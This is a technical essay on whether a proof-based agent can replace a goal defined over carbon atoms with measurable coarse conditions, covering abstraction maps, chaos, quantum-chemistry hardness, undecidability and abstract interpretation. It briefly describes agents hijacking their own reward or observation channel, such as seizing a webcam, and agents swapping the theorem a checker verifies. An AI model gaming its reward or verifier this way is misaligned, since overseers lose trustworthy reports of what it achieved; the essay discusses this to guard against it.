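# Replacing a goal defined over atoms with coarser conditions that can be proved

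## The goal over atoms and the agent that must prove it

A proof-based agent is a computer program that takes an action only when it has a formal proof that the action will meet a stated condition. If the condition concerns individual atoms, there are too many for any proof to track. A piece of diamond the size of a sugar cube contains more than 10²³. The proof has to use density, temperature or phase (the form the carbon takes, such as graphite or diamond) instead, each of which summarizes the state of an enormous number of atoms. Engineers routinely make this substitution and rarely have trouble with it, but an agent that acts only on proof needs to know exactly when it is legitimate, because the proof would still be valid even if the substitution were wrong.

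Computer scientists who verify hardware and software faced much the same difficulty decades ago. Even a small chip has too many possible states to list, so they worked out when a proof about a simplified system also holds for the full one. Physicists have their own account of why a few bulk quantities are enough to predict what a lump of matter will do. Diamond is a convenient example for combining the two because the goal is easy to define in terms of atoms and the bulk material is familiar.

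### The diamond maximizer

The test case comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that their builders intend. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article from an online encyclopedia of the field, poses the task of writing a program that would turn as much of the physical universe into diamond as possible, given unlimited computing power. The amount of diamond, by the article's definition, is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. (In a covalent bond, two atoms share electrons.)

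The goal of filling the universe with diamond is a useful example because its definition fits on one line, not because anyone wants the result. Most things that people might want from a powerful machine, such as human flourishing, are very hard to define, and a researcher who fails to build an agent that pursues them can't easily tell whether the definition or the rest of the design was at fault. A technical tutorial on the same subject, *ontology identification*, explains that diamond was chosen for this reason, since it separates the problem of finding the goal's objects inside the agent's model of the world from the other problems of specifying values.

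A commenter on the Arbital article objects that diamond is so easy to define that it tempts people to write a model of the world by hand and point to the diamond in it, which the commenter considers a dead end for the goals people really care about. That may well be right as a criticism of using diamond as a stand-in for human values. The objection matters less here, because the problem arises after someone has written the model and pointed to the diamond.

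The goal concerns the world, not the agent's sensors. An agent rewarded for webcam pictures of diamonds can do very well by seizing control of the webcam and feeding it pictures. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, make the same complaint about a well-known mathematical measure of intelligence that scores agents by a reward computed from their observations. The top scorers are likely to be agents that find clever ways to take over their own observation channel. A measure of how an agent would do in reality has to evaluate what happens to the environment, and their example of such a concrete goal is again the quantity of diamond, specified as an atomic structure. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems*, acknowledges that goals stated over percepts have one advantage, because the set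 of possible percepts stays the same when the agent revises its beliefs about physics. He rejects them anyway, since the builders of an agent care about what it does to its surroundings.

### An agent that acts only on proof

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a design that suits the diamond goal. They were mostly interested in agents that rewrite their own code and the logical problems that follow, but the outer structure of the design works for any action. The design has two parts, a verifier and a suggester, which can be arbitrarily clever and unreliable. After the agent makes an observation *o*, the suggester returns either an error or an action *a* with a formal proof. If the verifier finds that the proof is valid and that its conclusion is the required theorem, the agent carries out *a*. Otherwise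 it carries out a default action *d* that its builders chose in advance. Fallenstein and Soares suggest "do nothing" as the default.

Their required theorem compares expected utilities, meaning the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

EU(*o*, *a*) ≥ EU(*o*, *d*)

The agent therefore takes either the default action or one it has proved to be at least as good. If the logic's theorems are true, it never does worse in expectation than the default.

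This theorem is too weak for making diamond. Suppose the box holds graphite, and score an outcome 1 if the carbon ends up as diamond and 0 if it doesn't. Doing nothing scores 0 and every action scores at least 0, so every action passes, including the ones that burn the carbon. The diamond agent must instead prove that the goal will hold after it acts. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) discusses research on such agents, which take only actions they can prove will satisfy a particular condition.

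A proof about carbon also needs premises about carbon, such as how atoms bond, what heat does to them, and what is in the box at the start. In Fallenstein and Soares's design, these premises are part of the definition of EU, which contains essentially all of the agent's model of the environment. They make up the *trusted model*, the description of the environment that the proof takes as given. The verifier checks the reasoning from these premises but does not test the premises themselves. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard argues that because the agent has to assume a prior distribution over environments, its proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. That seems too strong, because a checked proof rules out errors in the reasoning from premises to conclusion, and a long calculation can easily contain such errors. But the conclusion is only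 as certain as the premises, and a false premise is one way that failure can follow a valid proof.

In 2014 all this was theory, though the general pattern was already old. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) traces the pairing of an untrusted front end with a small trusted checker from LCF, a proof system of the 1970s, to current proof checkers such as Lean. The proposer is new, because language models can now write a proposed change to a system along with a proof that the change is acceptable, and only the checker has to be trusted. Amin demonstrates this on a programming-language interpreter whose rules a program may change, provided a Lean proof shows that the change merely extends the old behaviour. The checker accepted a new rule under which applying a number to other numbers multiplies them, and rejected a rule that would have doubled every numerical result.

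*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes a working system in which the agent rewrites its own code while a fixed Lean program re-checks every result. The fixed program ignores the agent's own reports of success and verifies the original task statement together with the returned proof. It rejects any proof that contains top-level Lean commands, because an agent could use them to replace the theorem it was supposed to prove with an unrelated one.

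A version of the same worry applies to the diamond agent. A checker can establish that a proof proves a given statement, but not that the statement is the one the builders wanted. If the goal is about atoms and the proof is about density, the agent seems to have proved a different statement. This does no harm if the statement about density implies the one about atoms, but somebody has to show that it does.

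### A map with two levels

The Arbital article says that the agent will need coarser descriptions. A realistic diamond maximizer, with bounded computing power, would use what the article calls a multi-level map. It would know in principle that an airplane is made of atoms, but would think about wings when doing aerodynamics, atoms when doing chemistry and nuclei when doing nuclear engineering. When the article was written, nobody had proposed a formalism for doing probability theory with such maps, even for an agent with infinite computing power.

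A note near the end of the article suggests trying just two levels. The agent should be able to leave the lower level partly unfilled, and the map between the levels should allow for probabilities. The agent should also be able to learn the map from evidence, starting from a prior over many possible maps, instead of being given a handmade one. This last requirement makes the problem so open, because a good deal of established mathematics already applies to a handmade map with one lower level, one upper level and a fixed rule leading from the lower to the upper. How the goal should adapt when the agent revises its lower level is a separate, harder problem.

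### States, blocks and predicates

Four carbon atoms in a row inside a larger crystal are enough to illustrate the definitions. For each one, we record only the number of carbon atoms bonded to it, from 0 to 4, which may include atoms outside the row. We pretend that every combination can occur.

A *microstate* is a complete description of the system at the finest level of the model. For a real crystal, it might give the position, momentum and bonding of every atom. In the toy case, it is a list of four numbers, such as (4, 4, 3, 4). The set of all microstates is *X*, which has 5⁴ = 625 members in the toy case.

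A *coarse state* is a description of a system by a few quantities, and very many microstates can share the same one. In the toy, the coarse state is the total of the four numbers, so the set of coarse states, *Y*, has 17 members, the whole numbers from 0 to 16.

The *abstraction map* *f*: *X* → *Y* assigns each microstate its coarse state. Here *f* adds up the list, so *f*(4, 4, 3, 4) = 15. All microstates with the same coarse state *y* form a *block*, written *f*⁻¹(*y*) = {*x* ∈ *X* : *f*(*x*) = *y*}. The block of 15 contains four microstates, since the missing bond can belong to any of the four atoms.

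The *exact predicate* *P* is the goal, written as a yes-or-no condition on microstates. In the toy example, *P*(*x*) is true when at least three of the four atoms have four carbon neighbours. The *coarse predicate* *Q* is a yes-or-no condition on coarse states that replaces *P* in the agent's proof. One candidate for *Q* is "the total is at least 15".

An agent that knows only the total cannot evaluate *P* directly. How much the total tells it depends on the block:

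| Total *y* | Microstates in the block | Of these, how many satisfy *P* |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 4 | 4 |
| 14 | 10 | 4 |
| 13 | 20 | 4 |
| 12 | 35 | 4 |
| 11 or less | 555 | 0 |

If the total is 15 or 16, the agent can be sure of *P* without knowing which atom has how many neighbours. It can't be sure if the total is 14, because the microstates (4, 4, 4, 2) and (4, 4, 3, 3) both add up to 14 and only the first satisfies *P*. So "the total is at least 15" is a *sound* coarse predicate, meaning that it is true only where every microstate in the block satisfies *P*, and "the total is at least 14" is unsound. Checking soundness means comparing *Q* with the microstates in the blocks, and for a real crystal nobody can do that by writing out a table.

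### One cubic centimetre of carbon

Now for the real crystal. The diamond structure repeats in small cubes with sides of 3.567 × 10⁻⁸ cm, each containing the equivalent of eight whole atoms. Stevesque's *Crystal Structure* does the division, 8 / (3.567 × 10⁻⁸ cm)³, and gets about 1.76 × 10²³ atoms per cubic centimetre. Call this number *N*, and suppose that the box contains *N* carbon atoms throughout. (If *N* could vary, the agent might meet a goal stated as a percentage by throwing out most of the carbon and keeping one good crumb.) Write *n*₄(*x*) for the number of carbon atoms that have four carbon neighbours in microstate *x*. The exact predicate is then:

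*P*(*x*) is true when *n*₄(*x*) / *N* ≥ 0.99

The goal here is to reach a threshold amount of diamond, which differs slightly from the original diamond maximizer's goal of making as much diamond as possible. The threshold provides the definite statement that a proof needs.

The threshold can't be 100%, because a diamond has a surface. If the cubic centimetre is a cube whose six faces are all of the type crystallographers label (001), its surface area is 6 square centimetres, or 6 × 10¹⁴ square nanometres. According to *A Reactive Molecular Dynamics Study of Hydrogenation on Diamond Surfaces* (2021), each carbon atom on a bare surface of this type starts out with two dangling bonds (bonds with no partner), and there are about 32 dangling bonds per square nanometre. That makes about 16 surface atoms per square nanometre, so the cube has nearly 10¹⁶ surface atoms, or roughly 5 in every 10⁸ of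 its atoms.

The surface atoms do rearrange, but not enough to meet the definition. *Theoretical study of hydrogen-covered diamond (100) surfaces* describes how adjacent surface atoms move together into bonded pairs, and how hydrogen can attach to the remaining bonds. Each paired atom has three carbon neighbours. Hydrogen can fill the fourth place, but the definition requires carbon there, so these atoms fail the test in any real diamond cube of this shape, even if the inside is perfect.

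A 99% threshold allows about 1.76 × 10²¹ atoms to fail, some 180,000 times the number on the surface. But surface atoms make up a larger share of a smaller cube, and by the same arithmetic a flawless diamond cube about 50 nanometres across would miss the threshold. Impurities can also use up the allowance. A nitrogen atom in a carbon atom's place deprives up to four carbon atoms of a carbon neighbour, so nitrogen atoms scattered singly at a concentration of 0.25% would use up the whole 1%.

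The coarse state of the box could be its density, temperature and pressure, and *Q* could be a condition such as "the density is at least 3.5 grams per cubic centimetre". We have not yet shown whether this particular *Q* is any good. Whether any such *Q* can replace *P* depends on the answers to two questions.

One question is whether *P* holds of the microstate whenever *Q* holds of the coarse state at the same moment, that is, whether *Q*(*f*(*x*)) implies *P*(*x*) for every *x* in *X*. The table showed the answer for four atoms.

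The other concerns the action and the time that passes after it. The agent's proof starts from the present coarse state, applies a rule for what the action does to coarse states, and predicts a coarse state where *Q* is true. The prediction is useful only if the actual microstate ends up in the predicted block, and even the toy example shows how this can fail. Suppose a gas strips the first of the four atoms of all its bonds if that atom is already short of a neighbour, and the second atom loses one bond as a result. Of two microstates with a total of 15, (4, 4, 4, 3) stays as it is, but (3, 4, 4, 4) turns into (0, 3, 4, 4), which has a total of 11 and fails *P*. Both satisfied *Q* and *P* before the gas came in, and no rule that uses only the total can distinguish them. So even when *Q* implies *P* at every moment, the agent still has to check whether the implication survives the action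 and the passage of time.

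## Why the exact condition cannot be checked or proved atom by atom

The agent could avoid both questions by ignoring density and proving *P* directly from the atoms. It would face four obstacles: the number of atoms, ignorance of their arrangement, the growth of small errors over time, and the dependence of bonds on electrons. Even with a computer of unlimited size, the agent would still not know where the atoms are.

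### The number of atoms

Suppose the agent has the complete microstate. Checking *P* then means counting the four-bonded atoms one at a time, which takes time proportional to *N*. A processor that checks a billion atoms per second would need about 5.6 million years, but the work is easy to divide, and a billion such processors would finish in two days.

Storing the microstate is harder. Each atom's position takes three numbers and its momentum takes three more. At eight bytes per number, the usual size in scientific computing, that makes 48 bytes per atom:

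(1.76 × 10²³ atoms) × (48 bytes per atom) ≈ 8.4 × 10²⁴ bytes

This would fill more than eight trillion one-terabyte drives. Recording only the bonds hardly helps, because each atom needs four labels, and a label that identifies one atom among 10²³ takes nearly 10 bytes. Describing the perfect crystal once and listing only the exceptions works better, but at the 99% threshold that list could still have 1.76 × 10²¹ entries. A proof that handled each atom separately would need at least one step per atom.

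If the agent could look up any atom, a random sample of a million would usually give the fraction of four-bonded atoms to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. That would satisfy most engineers, but it wouldn't prove *P*, because the sample might have missed the faulty atoms by chance.

### Ignorance of the microstate

In reality nobody can hand over the microstate. The agent has measurements, such as the weight and size of the sample or the way it scatters X-rays, and enormous numbers of microstates would produce the same readings. If *E* is the set of microstates compatible with the evidence, the agent has to prove:

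*P*(*x*) for every *x* in *E*

More memory does not shrink *E*. To see how large *E* is, suppose the evidence somehow established that the box holds a diamond whose only flaw is that nitrogen atoms occupy 0.1% of the places in the crystal. The number of ways to choose those places has about 6 × 10²⁰ digits.

Yet one short argument covers all of them. Each nitrogen atom can make at most four carbon atoms fail, so nitrogen can cause only about 0.4% of the carbon to fail. The surface adds a negligible number, so *P* holds wherever the nitrogen is. *P* can therefore be proved even when *E* is huge, provided that all its members share some feature that guarantees *P*. Real evidence seldom establishes such a feature, though, and if even one microstate in *E* fails *P*, no proof exists.

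### Small errors that grow

The proof also has to cover what the atoms do after the agent acts. In a system of many particles, two almost identical starting states usually drift apart exponentially, as *Lyapunov Exponent and the Solid-Fluid Phase Transition* explains. If the initial difference is *d*(0), the difference after time *t* is roughly

*d*(*t*) ≈ *d*(0) × e^(λ*t*)

as long as it remains small. Here λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent, and the error doubles every (ln 2)/λ.

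A rough value for carbon comes from simulations of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. In *Chaotic Dynamics of Polyatomic Systems with an Emphasis on DNA Models* (2021), the fastest vibrations went through more than 10⁴ oscillations before the motion became fully chaotic, even at temperatures up to 4000 K. Diamond's fastest vibrations have a frequency of about 40 trillion per second, close to the values that *From layered 2D carbon to 3D tetrahedral original allotropes C12 and C18* (2024) reports for some proposed new forms of carbon. If diamond behaves like graphene in this respect, 1/λ is at least

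10⁴ / (4 × 10¹³ per second) = 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds

and the error doubles every 0.17 nanoseconds at the fastest. Borrowing the figure from graphene is a guess, but diamond's vibrations do get scrambled too. According to *Large-amplitude periodic atomic vibrations in diamond* (2018), an arbitrary pattern of displacements quickly breaks up, and only certain special patterns should persist.

An eight-byte number can specify an atom's position in a one-centimetre box to within about 10⁻¹⁸ metres, far less than the width of a nucleus. That error doubles every 0.17 nanoseconds, so after four nanoseconds it has grown to 10⁻¹¹ metres, about a fifteenth of the distance between bonded atoms in diamond. Each further doubling requires one more binary digit in each starting number, so a forecast for one second would need nearly six billion digits, or some 700 megabytes, per number. In the graphene simulations,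 the growth rate λ increased with the square of the energy density, so errors should grow about 180 times more slowly at room temperature than at 4000 K. Even then, they would double 30 million times in one second.

The problem is less severe for a cold diamond than these figures suggest. *Crossover of dynamical instability and chaos in the supercritical state* (2020), a simulation study of simple model atoms, describes how atoms in a solid oscillate within a roughly fixed environment, while atoms in a liquid also move from one environment to another. So chaos makes it impossible to predict where a carbon atom is within its small range of movement, but the atom keeps the same four neighbours and *n*₄ doesn't change. When atoms change neighbours, as they must if the agent is turning graphite into diamond, the agent can't predict *which* atoms will end up short of a neighbour, though it may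 still be able to predict how many.

### Bonds depend on electrons

A covalent bond depends on what the shared electrons are doing, although bonding has so far appeared in the microstate as if it were a plain fact about each atom, like its position. Chemists can usually judge whether two atoms are bonded from the distance between them, which works well in an undisturbed crystal. But that judgment becomes arbitrary when a bond is half-broken, as many will be while graphite turns into diamond.

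To derive the bonds from physics, chemists usually treat the nuclei as fixed, because they are much heavier than electrons, and look for the electrons' *ground state*, the state of lowest energy. *Position* (2026), which argues for machine learning in quantum chemistry, reports that the computation required by exact methods grows exponentially with the number of electrons and orbitals. Even CCSD(T), a standard high-accuracy approximation, requires computation that grows as the seventh power of the system's size. Doubling the size therefore multiplies the computation by 128, and going from a hundred atoms to the whole box would multiply it by more than 10¹⁴⁸.

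A better algorithm might exist, but probably not one that works for every system of electrons. In *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory*, Schuch and Verstraete (2007) proved that finding the ground-state energy is QMA-hard when the electrons move in a magnetic field that can differ from site to site. QMA is a class of yes-or-no problems for which a quantum computer can quickly check a proposed proof of a "yes", though finding the answer may be very hard. A fast method for any QMA-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in QMA, and most researchers doubt that such a method exists, even for quantum computers. Schuch and Verstraete started from a lattice of quantum particles that was already known to be hard, and replaced its interactions step by step until they had electrons hopping between sites. The strengths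 and directions of the magnetic fields encode the details of the hard problem.

*Density functional theory*, the most widely used method for such calculations, replaces the full state of the electrons with their density at each point in space. In principle this loses nothing, because a universal formula gives the ground-state energy from the density. But Schuch and Verstraete proved that evaluating the formula precisely is itself QMA-hard. A coarse description can therefore contain all the information the agent needs without making the problem any easier.

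A box of carbon has no specially arranged magnetic fields. In *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete*, O'Gorman, Irani and colleagues (2021) removed the fields from the proof but encoded the hard problem in the choice of orbitals, the building blocks the calculation uses to describe the electrons' state. They left open the case that matters for diamond, in which only nuclei at fixed positions attract the electrons.

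Hardness in the worst case also doesn't show that ordinary materials are hard. Schuch and Verstraete point out that density functional theory works very well in practice, where much lower accuracy is enough. *Quantum algorithm for weakly correlated molecular electronic ground states* (2026) gives an efficient quantum method for a class of molecules under three assumptions, which researchers expect to hold when the electrons are only weakly correlated. Diamond is probably one of the easier cases too. The agent's more immediate problem is that a good approximation isn't a proof. The agent would need a guarantee on the error that comes from the choice of orbitals, which O'Gorman and colleagues note that chemists generally don't have.

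### Properties that no algorithm can decide

For some mathematical models of materials, no algorithm can calculate the phase from how the particles interact, so the agent may not be able to use such a calculation to avoid checking individual bonds. The results start from the *spectral gap*, the energy difference between a system's ground state and its next-lowest state. At zero temperature, the gap has to close for the material to change phase.

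In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) considered a square grid of identical particles, each with finitely many possible states, in which only neighbours interact. A few finite matrices specify the interactions and define the *Hamiltonian*, which determines the energies of the whole grid. The system is gapped if every large enough grid has a single ground state, separated from the next energy level by more than some fixed amount. It is gapless if the energies above the ground state merge into a continuous range as the grid grows to infinity. Cubitt and colleagues proved that no algorithm can tell from the matrices which case holds, even when one of them is guaranteed to hold.

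Their proof uses the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it in every case. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (Tachikawa, 2022) gives a short version of the argument. Suppose a program *H* always answers correctly. Write another program, *D*, which takes the text of any program and uses *H* to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. *D* then loops forever if the answer is yes and halts if the answer is no. When *D* is run on its own text, it halts if and only if it doesn't halt, which is a contradiction, so *H* cannot exist.

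For each whole number *n*, Cubitt and colleagues built a Hamiltonian whose gap depends on whether a universal computer halts on input *n*:

1. The digits of *n* go into the interactions as an angle. A standard quantum procedure reads them back out, and a universal Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can run any program, takes them as its input.
2. The interactions make the ground state a superposition of all the steps of this computation. Nothing actually runs. The lowest-energy state is a record of the whole run.
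3. An extra term adds energy if the machine halts. Alone, this energy would fade away as the grid grew. The particles therefore also form a never-repeating pattern of tiles, with squares of larger and larger sizes and a copy of the computation along one edge of each. If the machine halts, the number of squares big enough to include the halting step grows with the area of the grid, and their energies add up.
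4. The last step combines all this with a gapless system and one extra state of zero energy. If the machine halts, the added energy pushes the continuous range upwards and leaves the extra state alone at the bottom, with a gap of at least 1. If the machine never halts, the continuous range stays at the bottom and the system is gapless.

An algorithm that decides whether the matrices give a gap would therefore solve the halting problem. To find out whether the machine halts on *n*, one would write down the matrices for *n* and run the algorithm on them.

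*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to chains of particles. Never-repeating tilings don't exist on a chain, so the proof uses interactions that divide it into segments whose length adjusts to the machine's halting time. The correspondence is reversed in this construction, so the chain is gapless if the machine halts.

Bausch, Cubitt and Watson (2021), in *Uncomputability of Phase Diagrams*, came closer to laboratory physics by letting one parameter vary continuously, as pressure might. Their model has two phases that differ in a quantity averaged over the whole material, and no algorithm can determine which phase occurs at each value of the parameter. Even a very simple phase diagram can be uncomputable. Purcell, Li and Cubitt (2024), in *Chaitin Phase Transition*, constructed a model with just one transition, at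 a value equal to the probability that a certain universal computer halts on random input, which no algorithm can compute to arbitrary precision.

A true statement may have no proof, which is a further problem for an agent that acts only on proof. Shiraishi (2026), in *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable*, studied whether a single state of a grid can minimize every local interaction at once. For particles with any fixed number of states, some algorithm correctly decides whether this is possible on grids of every size. But Shiraishi also constructed interactions for which such a state exists on grids of every size, although this cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, assuming the axioms are consistent. These interactions encode a machine that searches for a contradiction in the axioms, so a proof would also show that the axioms are consistent, which Gödel's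 second incompleteness theorem says cannot be proved from the axioms themselves.

These theorems don't make the box of carbon undecidable, because they concern infinite systems, or grids of every size at once. For a grid of one known size, the Hamiltonian is a finite matrix, and ordinary linear algebra gives its energies. A finite volume of carbon is similarly decidable, because a fine enough grid of positions and a limit on the energy reduce the problem to a finite calculation at any chosen accuracy. Nobody could carry out that calculation, though, because even with just two states per atom, the matrix would have 2^*N* rows, a number with about 5 × 10²² digits. Tachikawa objects to philosophers who dismiss the gap theorem on the grounds that finite systems are computable, since it is strange to call something computable when computing it is impossible in practice. That is fair, but the obstacle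 for carbon is then the size of the calculation, not the halting problem.

The interactions are also nothing like carbon's, and Cubitt and colleagues call their own models highly artificial. *Undecidability of the spectral gap in rotationally symmetric Hamiltonians* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2024) showed that undecidability survives when the interactions look the same after a quarter turn, but Castilla-Castellano and Lucia also describe such models as often convoluted. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) proved that adding an arbitrarily small energy to one state of each particle in the one-dimensional construction makes the gap decidable throughout the family, by checking chains up to a fixed length. It is unclear whether the two-dimensional construction is equally fragile.

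The theorems do matter to anyone who writes the agent's trusted model, because a trend in small simulations of carbon is not a proof about a cubic centimetre of it. Physicists often simulate larger and larger samples and assume that the trend continues. But some of Cubitt and colleagues' grids look gapless until they reach a certain size, when a gap suddenly opens, and no algorithm can compute that size in general. Finite calculations can still prove some things about infinite systems. *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (Xu, Schötz and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for proving tighter and tighter upper limits on the gap in the interior of an infinite material, but it also shows that no general method can do the same for lower limits.

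### What a coarser description can remove

Describing the box by its density, temperature and pressure solves the storage problem, since three numbers replace some 10²⁵ bytes. The agent can also measure the density, and if *Q* is sound, it doesn't need to know which microstate in the block is the real one. Someone still has to prove that *Q* is sound for the whole block, with an argument like the one about nitrogen.

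Chaos is less straightforward. Losing track of individual atoms does no harm if the coarse quantities have *closed dynamics*, meaning that their next values, or the probabilities of those values, depend only on their present values and the action. Mathematicians have proved limit theorems of roughly this kind for some gases. But a coarse description doesn't always have closed dynamics, as in the example of the four atoms exposed to the gas. Some cellular automata also appear to be computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to predict their later states is to simulate every step.

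The electrons are still there, but the agent can stop calculating their behavior. Instead, the trusted model can include a premise from experiments that carbon with a certain structure and density has nearly all its atoms bonded to four others. This makes the proof much shorter, but the proof is only as reliable as those experiments.

A coarser description does not help where undecidability applies, because phase is already a coarse property. In the phase-diagram model of Bausch and colleagues, the quantity that no algorithm can predict is a single average over the whole material. For carbon, the agent can avoid the general problem because experimenters have mapped much of the range of temperatures and pressures at which diamond and graphite are stable.

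## When a coarse condition implies the exact one at a single moment

For four atoms, a table of all 625 microstates was enough to show which totals guarantee the goal. A cubic centimetre of carbon needs a method that reasons about whole blocks without listing their members. Computer scientists have used one since Cousot and Cousot (1977) set it out in *Abstract interpretation*, a paper on analysing a program without running it. *Abstract Interpretation*, a later survey with the same title (Cousot and Cousot, 2014), describes the method as a theory of approximation for the mathematical descriptions of complex or infinite systems in general, not only programs.

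### Reasoning about sets of numbers

Suppose a loop computes 1000/(2*i*) + 100/(2*i* − 5) for each whole number *i* from 0 to 4. *Limits and Difficulties in the Design of Under-Approximation Abstract Domains* (Ascari, Bruni and Gori, 2024) uses this example to show how an analysis can look for divisions by zero. Instead of running the loop, the analysis tracks each quantity only by an interval that contains all its possible values. Since *i* lies in [0, 4], 2*i* lies in [0, 8] and 2*i* − 5 lies in [−5, 3]. Both intervals contain zero, so the analysis gives two warnings. The first is right, because 2*i* is 0 when *i* is 0. The second is a false alarm, because 2*i* − 5 is always odd and so never zero, but an interval can't record that.

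Two functions connect the exact values with the intervals. The *abstraction function* α takes a set of whole numbers to the smallest interval that contains it. The *concretization function* γ takes an interval to the set of all whole numbers in it. For example:

α({0, 2, 4, 6, 8}) = [0, 8]

γ([0, 8]) = {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8}

Converting the set to an interval and back adds 1, 3, 5 and 7. This conversion can add members but never removes any, so anything true of every member of the larger set is also true of every member of the original.

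The two functions form a *Galois connection*, which means that for every set *S* and every interval *A*,

α(*S*) ⊆ *A* if and only if *S* ⊆ γ(*A*).

The right-hand side means that *A* correctly describes *S*, and checking it directly could require going through infinitely many numbers. The left-hand side compares two intervals, which can be done by comparing their endpoints. The formula also makes α(*S*) the *best abstraction* of *S*, because any other interval that correctly describes *S* must contain α(*S*).

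Some families of abstract values have no best abstraction. For example, if we can describe a disc only by a polygon drawn around it, no polygon is the most precise, because we can always cut off a corner to get a smaller one. A Galois connection requires every set to have a most precise description, as Cousot's web page *Abstract Interpretation* (2008) explains, but the theory has other versions for families in which some sets have none.

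### From intervals to blocks

For the carbon, the exact values are microstates and each abstract value is a set of coarse states. If *S* is a set of microstates and *T* is a set of coarse states, then

α(*S*) = {*f*(*x*) : *x* ∈ *S*}

γ(*T*) = {*x* ∈ *X* : *f*(*x*) ∈ *T*}

Here γ(*T*) is the union of the blocks in *T*. α and γ again form a Galois connection, because α(*S*) ⊆ *T* and *S* ⊆ γ(*T*) both mean that every microstate in *S* has its coarse state in *T*. *Generalized Strong Preservation by Abstract Interpretation* (Ranzato and Tapparo, 2004) shows that every partition of the states gives an abstract interpretation of this kind.

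In the four-atom example, α maps the microstate (4, 4, 4, 2) to the total 14, and γ maps 14 back to all ten microstates in its block. An agent that knows only the total has to allow for all ten.

The goal is also a set of microstates, those that satisfy *P*, and coarse states can describe it in two natural ways. The *inner approximation* contains a coarse state *y* if every microstate in the block of *y* satisfies *P*, and the *outer approximation* contains *y* if at least one does. (We assume that no block is empty.) A coarse predicate *Q* is sound exactly when it is true only inside the inner approximation, so the inner approximation is the most permissive sound predicate.

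Sometimes the two approximations coincide. A coarse predicate *Q* is *exact* if *Q*(*f*(*x*)) = *P*(*x*) for every microstate *x*. An exact *Q* exists if and only if *P* is constant on every block. If *P* is constant on every block, we can define *Q*(*y*) as the value of *P* on the block of *y*. Conversely, if an exact *Q* exists, any two microstates *x* in the same block have the same coarse state *f*(*x*), so they have the same value of *Q*(*f*(*x*)) and therefore of *P*(*x*).

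An exact predicate is possible even with infinitely many states. In *Abstraction as the Key for Invariant Verification*, Bensalem, Graf and Lakhnech consider a system that any number of readers and writers may try to use, and require that no writer is active while a reader is. The states can be sorted into four blocks by whether any readers are active and whether any writers are. The requirement fails everywhere in the block where both are active and holds everywhere in the other three, so knowing a state's block is enough to tell whether the state meets the requirement.

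For the four atoms, the total does not always determine whether *P* holds. A total of 15 or 16 gives "yes", 11 or less gives "no", and 12, 13 or 14 gives "unknown". Of the 17 microstates that satisfy *P*, the agent can recognize only five from the total. The other 12 are among the 65 microstates for which the answer is "unknown".

We could make *P* exact for any amount of carbon by choosing *n*₄, the number of four-bonded atoms, as the coarse state, but no instrument measures *n*₄. The agent needs coarse quantities that it can measure and predict, and with those it will usually have to accept some unknowns.

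### Refusing a true plan and accepting a false one

*Completeness* is the converse of soundness, and means that *P*(*x*) implies *Q*(*f*(*x*)). An exact predicate has both properties. In program verification, as Cousot explains, an unsound method may certify an incorrect program, and an incomplete one may raise false alarms about a correct program.

Calculations can be incomplete in a similar way. Ranzato and Tapparo use the example of keeping only the signs of numbers. The square of a negative number is positive, so knowing a number's sign is enough to know the sign of its square. But the sum of −1 and 1 is 0, while "negative plus positive" could have any sign. The rule for adding signs is still sound, because "any sign" includes zero, but it is less precise than the exact calculation.

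If *Q* is incomplete, the diamond agent can reject plans that would have worked. It then takes its default action and the carbon stays graphite, which is only a minor loss. If *Q* is unsound, the agent can find a valid proof of *Q*, act on it, and ruin the carbon. A predicate that is never true is sound, but an agent that used it would always take its default action. Soundness matters more, but the agent also needs an inner approximation large enough to include some states it can bring about.

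The outer approximation can't justify an action meant to reach the goal. For instance, it contains the total 14, although most microstates in that block fail *P*. *An iterative approach to precondition inference using constrained Horn clauses* (2018) makes the corresponding distinction for programs, where an outer approximation gives *necessary* conditions for success and an inner one gives *sufficient* conditions. Most of the methods it reviews for reasoning backwards from a desired result find necessary conditions, but an agent that acts on proof needs sufficient ones.

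Outer approximations are useful for proving that something bad has been avoided. Suppose the bad condition is that one of the four atoms has no carbon neighbours. The other three can contribute at most 12 to the total, so the outer approximation consists of the totals from 0 to 12. A total of 13 lies outside it and proves that the bad condition is false, though it doesn't prove *P*. Avoiding a bad condition is the same as reaching its opposite, whose inner approximation is everything outside the bad condition's outer approximation. Ascari and colleagues point out that program analyses have concentrated on outer approximations because most of them aim to prove the absence of bugs.

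There is one more way to get this wrong. The agent has to describe the possible *outcomes* of its plan as well as the goal, and an inner approximation of the outcomes is no use for proving success. Goubault and Putot, in *Under-approximations of computations in real numbers based on generalized affine arithmetic*, work through the example of *x*² − *x* when *x* can be anywhere between 2 and 3. The true range of values is [2, 6]. Ordinary interval arithmetic gives the outer range [1, 7], and their own method gives the inner range [4.25, 5.25]. The two ranges support different statements:

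- For every *x* in [2, 3], the result is somewhere in [1, 7].
- For every number in [4.25, 5.25], some *x* in [2, 3] produces it.

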